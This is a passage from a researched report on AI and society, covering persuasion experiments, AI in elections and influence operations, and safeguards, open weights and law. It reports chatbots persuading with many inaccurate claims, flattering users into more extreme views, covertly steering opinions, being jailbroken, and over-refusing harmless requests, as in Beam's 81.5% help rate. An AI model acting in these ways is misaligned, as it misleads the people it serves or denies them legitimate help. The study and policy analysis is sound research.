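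A conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Both results are evidence against the fear that AI will sway voters mainly by tailoring messages to each of them.

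Facts and evidence made more difference. Models told to concentrate on information moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But models that made more claims also tended to be less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

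The false claims were probably a side effect of this, not the reason it worked. A model told to invent evidence made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce dozens of claims runs out of good ones.

In the experiments, extra training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A group that wanted a persuasive chatbot would therefore not need a leading company's permission.

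Chatbots were less persuasive about real candidates, at least in the United States. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effect was probably smaller in the United States because voters there had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

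Even the American effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although every chatbot had instructions to be truthful. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

In one study, AI was also more persuasive than expert debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters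 took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 people, AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour, so a study that measures only opinions is a poor guide to whether people will vote, protest or cooperate differently.

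### Why the same ability serves truth and falsehood

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and a chatbot then responded to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average.

To find out why this works, the same researchers repeated the conversations with 2,193 more people and changed one feature at a time (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in the other, compared with a change of 1.4 among people who chatted about an unrelated subject. The effect did not detectably change when the researchers disclosed that the AI would try to change people's minds, presented the exchange as a debate or halved the length of the replies,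 though the experiments could have missed modest differences. When they told the AI to avoid facts and reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, a clear sign that evidence is important to the effect.

Most people who believed the theory still believed it after the conversation. In the more successful experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it. That is still a large effect for one conversation, given that many psychologists had thought such beliefs were almost immune to evidence.

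A chatbot can also talk people into a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory. In the first experiment, a chatbot arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and one arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. That model had no safeguards, but the ordinary version of GPT-4o changed belief almost as much in both directions.

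The likely explanation is that people respond to a stream of specific, relevant claims that they have no time to check. In the contest with the debaters, listeners' sense that a speaker had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that speaker's claims that were false. A chatbot can even mislead with true statements, for instance by describing several real government cover-ups to make an imaginary one seem likely.

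Truth did have some advantages. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained almost as effective at debunking them. One newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them. Corrections immediately after the conversation reduced belief to below its starting level. People persuaded of a theory were only slightly more willing to post in favour of it, while successful debunking greatly reduced such posts. Whether persuasive AI makes people better informed therefore depends heavily on its instructions and on who writes them.

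### How long the effects last

| Experiment | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policy issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Candidates and a ballot measure | More than a month | About a third |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | Two months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policy issues | Five to ten months | About 14% |

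In the 2026 experiments, the effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so a campaign would do best to reach people shortly before they vote. Changes in conspiracy belief seem to last longer, perhaps because people remember a strong objection to a theory once they have learned it, while party loyalty and the news keep pulling political opinions back. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would have a larger or more lasting effect.

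### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Sceptics doubt that these effects carry over to everyday use, where someone may only want a recipe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by building their own chatbot service and recruiting 3,160 American voters to use it.

After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbots were to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

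The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have changed support by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation by 21 points.

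The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot had few openings to mention basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the study added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Low exposure was not the only reason, since people whose habits led to more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded. A typical hidden mention was also only 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so it contained much less argument.

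This is strong evidence that a company could not easily change a nation's opinions by slipping a few sentences into everyday answers. It is weaker evidence about a more determined effort, because the researchers gave the chatbot restrained instructions, chose one fairly obscure issue and did not train the model to persuade. A more determined effort might also be easier to notice. Even in this study, people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. That could limit its influence, since DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased.

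A rough calculation illustrates how limited exposure and fading together shrink the effect. Suppose an election has a million voters and a chatbot conversation changes the votes of 4% of the people who have it. If everyone had the conversation just before voting, 40,000 votes would change. Now suppose half of the voters use chatbots, a tenth of those users have a serious conversation about the election, and a third of the effect lasts until polling day. Then 50,000 people have the conversation, it persuades 2,000 of them, and about 670 vote differently. That is one-sixtieth of the first figure, but still enough to decide a very close race.

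Even this figure assumes that every chatbot favours the same candidate. Epoch AI estimated that about 4.3% of American adults used Claude in a given week in spring 2026. If only one chatbot favoured a candidate, and that share of voters used it, the same calculation would give about 57 votes.

The least certain number is the share of users who discuss the election. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At the 0.51% rate, someone who had 200 conversations during a campaign would, on average, have one about the election. People who already follow politics probably have most of these conversations, though, and they tend to have the firmest opinions.

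Political use of AI also rises around elections, when it matters most. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* found that election-related activity made up under 0.5% of use for the year but just over 1% in the final weeks of the American campaign. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that the share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May 2026. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, though a slanted explanation could still affect a vote without recommending anyone.

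### AI in elections from 2024 to 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, which many people had expected AI fakes to disrupt. They judged that half were not meant to deceive, and thought people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. In September 2024, American intelligence officials said AI was speeding up foreign influence campaigns but had not yet revolutionised them.

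AI was much more visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026, often because campaigns used it in their own advertisements. According to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 advertisements containing AI-generated material by mid-October. Most did not disclose the use of AI. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reported that the great majority came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes.

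After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that the advertisements had not swayed voters. Republicans lost heavily, and James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often faked, won a Senate seat in Texas. This suggests that fakes do not reliably win elections, but they may still have had an effect, because Talarico might have won by more without them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar areas where chance had decided who saw the advertisements.

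Dale Leal (2026) wrote in October, in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, that the social effects of the advertisements were still unknown. The vote count could not show those effects, just as it could not show the effects of the Slovak recording.

### Covert campaigns and their reach

AI companies can sometimes see an influence operation being prepared. In May 2024, OpenAI reported five such operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* notes that they reached few people. OpenAI rated them on a six-step scale of how far a campaign has spread, and none scored higher than two. A score of two means a campaign is active on several platforms but hasn't reached real communities. Ben Nimmo, who investigated such operations for OpenAI, told NPR that AI helped with volume and translation but not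 with the main problem of getting material in front of people credibly (Michigan Public, 2024).

Some later operations had the same trouble. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users invented American and Chinese-immigrant characters and asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins and online interactions. One aim was to stir up opposition to American data centres. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) sums up the result as "basically nothing".

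Other operators have tried to use the credibility of experts and news outlets instead of building an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed community of experts based in Israel. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that Iranian operatives invented seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Real outlets published some of the stories.

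The Iranian case partly gets around the obstacle Nimmo described, because a real newspaper already has readers who trust it. But there is no good estimate of how many people read or believed the stories. If readers later learn that their local paper printed the work of fictitious reporters, that could damage trust more than the stories did.

Company reports probably underestimate the problem. They leave out anyone who uses other models, and OpenAI may catch mainly careless operators. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that misuse of its product achieves little. The reports are good evidence that using AI does not guarantee an audience, but much weaker evidence about the most successful campaigns.

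### Do politicians gain by calling real evidence fake?

The best test of whether politicians benefit from dismissing true reports as fake is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025). In five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans saw reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called a written report misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic largely failed when people had seen a video of the scandal, and it did not reduce general trust in the media.

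The result for video may already be out of date. The data come from a time before convincing AI video was widely available, when viewers had better reason to believe what they saw. If people now treat a video more like a written allegation, the same denial might work against both. Repeating the experiment with today's viewers would be fairly easy.

In an experiment reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. More viewers were left uncertain than were deceived, and the uncertain viewers had less trust in news on social media. A fake can therefore affect trust even if few people believe it, though lower trust in social media may be a sensible response.

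People who ask a chatbot whether something is real may not get a reliable answer. Researchers at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected false claims about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had generated.

### What surveys of trust can show

In 1972, 46% of Americans said that most people can be trusted. By 2018 the figure was 34%, and the Pew Research Center found the same figure in 2023 and 2024. Trust in other people had declined for decades before chatbots, and seems to have stayed roughly level as they spread.

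The polling company Gallup found that 34% of Americans trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025 that had fallen to 28%, about two points a year. This decline can't simply be attributed to AI, because trust had fallen faster in the four years before ChatGPT, from 45% to 34%. Across the dozens of countries that the Reuters Institute surveys, trust in news held steady at about 40% from 2023 to 2025.

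These figures do not show that AI is harmless. Without AI, trust might have recovered after the Covid-19 pandemic, and a national average can hide a sharp fall among heavy AI users. Other influences on trust can also easily mask a small effect from AI. For example, Americans' trust in their government tends to rise among supporters of whichever party has just won the presidency and fall among its opponents.

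Comparing countries doesn't isolate AI's effect on trust, because countries where people use AI heavily also differ in wealth, age, media and politics, any of which could affect trust. A survey of heavy and light users can't easily show whether distrust or heavy use came first.

### Flattery and polarisation

Experiments can give stronger evidence of cause and effect. Flattering chatbots may harden people's political views, as well as make them less willing to repair a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports on 3,285 people who discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and saw it as unbiased, but thought the disagreeable one was very biased.

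This fits the worry that people will choose the chatbots that divide them. It also shows a limitation of the usual persuasion experiments, which measure whether AI can move people away from their views. A chatbot that makes each side's views more extreme could increase division while leaving the average opinion unchanged. If half of a group moves from 30 to 20 on a 100-point scale and the other half moves from 70 to 80, the average stays at 50 but the gap grows from 40 points to 60. However, these were short conversations, and more extreme opinions are not the same as hostility towards people who disagree.

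AI can also improve how opponents treat each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) studied a set of divisive online conversations in which one person had an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views in public. Their positions on the policy did not change. This is better evidence about cohesion than most persuasion studies because it measured how people regarded their opponents.

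### A study that could isolate AI's effect

To find out whether AI changes trust, researchers need to compare people whose amount or type of AI exposure was determined by chance. The study by Velez and colleagues is a good model because it randomly assigned people chatbots to use for weeks and let them choose what to discuss. A study of cohesion could give three groups different chatbots (an ordinary one, a flattering one and one that points out other people's perspectives) and pay a fourth group to use none. It should last about a year and include an election.

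The researchers would ask separately about trust in neighbours, strangers, established news organisations and unknown online accounts. They should also observe behaviour, such as whether people share money with a supporter of another party in an experimental game. After the election, they could ask whether the losing side accepts the result.

The study would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between them. Measuring everyone's trust at the start could cut that to about 3,200 per group if people's answers are fairly stable over time.

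Comparing individuals would still miss any harm that AI does to a whole community. If fake accounts make everyone in a town suspicious, people who never use a chatbot will become suspicious too, and the groups will look alike. Researchers also need to compare whole towns. Flooding a town with fake accounts would be unethical, but a social media platform could introduce better detection of AI-run accounts in some randomly chosen towns several months before the rest. It should not announce the change publicly, because the announcement itself might affect people's trust.

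If trust then held up better in the towns with fewer fake accounts, that would be good evidence that the accounts had been weakening it. Researchers would need many towns, because people in the same place share news and experiences. A recession or national scandal would affect both sets of towns, so it would be unlikely to explain a difference between them.

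## Restricting AI models: safeguards, access and law

Governments and AI companies have had to set rules for AI models without knowing how much the latest ones would help an attacker. Some experts want to keep most people from getting dangerous capabilities for as long as possible. Others expect those capabilities to spread regardless, and value restrictions mainly because they allow time to prepare.

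### Keeping capabilities from spreading

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases its approach on the control of older weapons. It is by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Governments have kept nuclear weapons from terrorists largely by guarding uranium and plutonium. The paper proposes similar control over the specialised chips and trained parameters, or weights, that advanced AI depends on. Governments would track the chips, and companies would protect the weights from theft. Developers would also build safeguards into their models and check who their customers are before giving expert help in fields such as virology.

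The comparison works better for chips than for weights. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments can apply controls there, whereas weights are a computer file that a thief can copy.

Amodei wants narrower laws. In January 2026, he favoured starting with transparency and thought a law aimed at biological weapons might soon be justified. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was calling for binding rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

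### Buying time to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that the nuclear comparison fails because AI gets cheaper so quickly. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four. A government trying to contain the capability would have to monitor a growing number of people who could build such a model on increasingly ordinary computers.

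Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use that time to strengthen its defences. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it first gave to selected organisations, including companies that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

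Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think strict control could make society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to run powerful models, everyone depends on those companies, and one theft or failure can do a great deal of damage. They also point out that a model often has no information about what a request is for. The same email could be honest marketing or an attempt to steal a password, so they would rather rely on spam filters and secure logins than on a model's refusal to write it. This argument is strong for email but weaker for detailed help with a dangerous virus, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for that, and most who do work in places that can vouch for them.

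The delay from containment is useful only if defenders can prepare before it ends. Containment is therefore more valuable in biology, where preparation is slow, while in cybersecurity a short delay may be enough for the best-prepared organisations.

The two positions overlap, because restrictions can lengthen a buffer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI to improve more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. But slowing the leading companies does not always give defenders more time. Suppose a leading company would reach a dangerous capability in January and a rival would publish a similar open-weight model in July. If the leader slows its training by six months and the rival doesn't, both models arrive in July and the buffer disappears. If the leader finishes in January, gives defenders access and delays general release, defenders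 still get six months. Slower training helps more if the rival also slows down, or if it was relying on the leader's published work to catch up.

### How safeguards work, and what they cost

Companies protect models with several layers of safeguards because each one sometimes fails. They start by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, includes an absolute ban on helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. But Amodei accepts that people can jailbreak any model, meaning they can get it to ignore its training.

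The second layer is therefore a classifier, a separate AI system that checks what the model writes and blocks dangerous material. The third is account checks, which let a developer give a known vaccine laboratory more help than an anonymous customer. Finally, monitoring can reveal patterns across requests that are hard to see in any single one.

A rough calculation shows why the layers need to be combined. According to Reflection, its open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, so about one in nine gets through. Suppose a company ran a similar model behind a filter that caught 95% of the requests the model failed to stop. Only about 0.6% of harmful requests would then succeed, but someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 43% chance of at least one success. If monitoring led the company to close the account after ten attempts, the chance would fall to about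 5%.

Real safeguards may do worse than this, because a request that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the filter, and a banned user can open another account. But one dangerous answer is far from enough to build a weapon. Amodei's patient adviser would have to help for weeks, which would give the safeguards many chances to detect the misuse.

Safeguards also cost money. Filters account for nearly 5% of running costs for some of Anthropic's models and bring in no extra revenue, and Amodei worries that competitors will save money by doing without them. Some competitors have never used them, and when he wrote, nothing required any company to keep them. A company that removes its filters keeps all the savings, while most of the risk falls on the public. Amodei compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by dropping its filters but all are worse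 off if everyone does.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. In Reflection's tests, Beam helped with only 81.5% of harmless requests. Many of those requests presumably looked suspicious, since few people would use a model that turned down ordinary questions so often. Scientists who work on dangerous diseases routinely ask questions that look suspicious.

One solution is to give trusted users more access. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic has withheld protein design and some other research abilities from general users of its most capable model. It also describes a RAND report that proposes nine overlapping measures against biological attacks, including restricted access to certain biological data and tools. The RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, is more concerned about open tools from universities than about drug companies' tools,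 because the companies already keep much of their data private. Guerra would let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive datasets and leave most biology open.

Such a system could slow research, and somebody would have to decide who is legitimate. Scientists at small or little-known institutions might find it hard to qualify. Identity checks also do little against an insider. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, was an army scientist who would have passed almost any check.

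### When test results trigger stricter protection

Several companies have promised to strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability they set in advance. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections meant for such a model, which it called AI Safety Level 3. These included filters for weapons-related conversations and better security against theft of the weights. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but after trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Amodei says Anthropic also applied the protections to several later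 models.

Under this approach, a developer needs good evidence that a model is safe before leaving out the extra protection. That makes sense when a mistake could kill many people. But the threshold becomes less useful as models improve. Once every leading model outscores virologists in exams, hardly any developer can rule out danger, and the important question is whether the safeguards are strong enough.

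Anthropic faced that question in late 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as explaining that the company had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models because its filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported the pause. Anthropic has set no public end date for it.

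Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company also made a separate decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. During the delay, Anthropic will improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

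The release pause is good evidence that poor safety test results can stop even a newly public company from selling a product. But Anthropic set the standard itself and will decide when its filters are good enough. The delay does not seem to have worried investors, since Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

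Outside checks could partly answer that objection. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and given them access to its models similar to what employees have. Their checks would be much stronger if they could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Of the four layers, only trained refusals come with an open-weight model, and users can remove those. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, its developer can improve the filters the same day, but the developer of an open-weight model can protect only the next version.

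Open-weight models are also close behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. When a closed model gains an ability dangerous enough to need strict safeguards, anyone may be able to download an open-weight model with the same ability within a year. Those safeguards therefore delay access by only months unless open-weight developers also restrict what they release.

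Developers of open-weight models can test for the worst case before release. In August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It concluded that the model added little to the biological abilities of existing open-weight models. This is a careful way to measure the risk added by one release, but it does not measure the combined effect of many releases.

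A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of small language models. These models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and the knowledge was hard to restore, even with extensive further training on such text. A filtered model could still use the missing information if someone supplied it, so filtering protects less well against a user who already has the right documents. The method also needs testing on much larger models, which can infer more of what was left out.

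There is a good case for keeping most models open. Much research on safeguards, including *Deep Ignorance*, depends on access to a model's weights. A water company can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own systems without showing them to an outside supplier. A small country can keep using an open-weight model even if an American company or the US government cuts off its access to closed ones.

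Open-weight models also limit the power of the few companies that can afford to build the best closed ones, which matters for social cohesion as well as competition. A biased chatbot could do more harm if most people had no alternative, and outsiders can examine an open-weight model for bias much more thoroughly than a closed one.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration weighed these benefits in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. That conclusion is worth revisiting now that open-weight models outscore virologists in exams. However, a US ban would leave Chinese models online and take away American alternatives such as Beam.

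The benefits of open-weight models mostly come from their general abilities. Few people who download a model need expert help with dangerous viruses, and those who do could use a closed model after an identity check. Leaving expert knowledge of dangerous viruses out of open-weight models would therefore preserve most of the benefits, and looks like a better compromise than a ban or no limits.

### The rules for AI developers

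| Rule | What it requires on weapons | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish similar plans and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
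| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce the same weapons risks before release | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law that the EU has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Companies monitor their models for cyber, biosecurity and chemical risks and have auditors check their controls | Voluntary, with companies now setting up audits |

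SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Casper uses the same figures to define a major attack. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law mainly makes companies publish their own plans and follow them, and does not set a maximum acceptable risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for a leading AI company, although breaking a public promise could also damage the company's reputation or help someone suing it.

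New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act that would have stopped developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's law. Amodei mentions Illinois's SB 315 as another transparency law of this kind.

The European code goes further. Companies that sign it must decide in advance which risks are unacceptable, and they must generally use outside evaluators as well as run their own tests. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act still requires every developer of a model with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw such a model. The code is the only one of the four sets of rules that directly addresses large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs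 or behaviour, which is part of the threat to social cohesion.

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

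Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The value of the audits will depend heavily on those standards, because an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do very little. *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) warned, in response to an earlier White House order on AI, that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

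The state and European rules also rely on fixed computing thresholds, which highly capable models can fall below. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each piece of text. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection first trained it on 23.8 trillion pieces of text, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Reflection then trained it further on about 10,500 advanced chips for four weeks. This further training also counts, and may have taken Beam past the European threshold but probably not California's. As training becomes more efficient, a growing number of highly capable models will fall below any fixed threshold. California's main duties also apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500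 million, which excludes many start-ups.

Amodei wants Congress to pass a federal law that includes outside testing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying the law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that most state rules could be stricter. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the federal rules. Mowshowitz agrees but adds that liability isn't enough on its own. An epidemic could cause far more damage than any company could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

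American laws also have little power over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights online. Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI but thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because even dictatorships don't want a massive bioterrorist attack. In his November essay, he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An agreement to keep the most dangerous virology out of open-weight models would be much more ambitious, but each country would give up very little, and an epidemic started with the help of either country's models could reach both.

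## Controlling materials, watching for attackers and preparing for attacks

Safeguards on AI models cannot stop someone who uses a model that lacks them or who knows enough to work without AI. Governments can also control the materials needed to make a weapon, look for people trying to make one, and prepare to limit the damage from an attack.

These measures stop different attackers. Steph Guerra's RAND team designed its nine overlapping defences against AI-assisted biological attacks at least ten times as bad as the Covid-19 pandemic. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes how the team sorted possible attackers into six types, from a person with few resources to a state whose AI and biology nearly match America's. Cutting off information and materials may be enough to stop the lone person, who has few other ways to get them, but it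 will not stop a state that can train its own scientists and grow what it needs in its own laboratories. Other countries can deter a state, whereas ideologically driven groups are harder to deter, though the authorities can often disrupt them.

A measure that fails against a government may therefore still be worth having. The RAND team thinks that the hardest of the nine measures would take more than four years to build, and that several would be less effective if the United States acted alone.

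### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA from suppliers, who make the requested sequence chemically and ship it. To screen an order, the supplier uses software to compare it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, then examines any match. The supplier also checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

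*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers could choose whether to use it.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later showed how unreliable these checks could be. With the FBI's approval, they sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for DNA containing sequences from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Thirty-six of the suppliers filled the orders. The DNA was harmless in itself, and only an expert could have turned it into a virus. The test is good evidence that the checks were weak, but it does not show that a novice could have started an epidemic.

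AI can also make software that relies on a list of known threats less reliable, because it can design a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a different sequence. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that existing screening software missed many such designs. Developers then updated the software, and the new versions caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been toxic.

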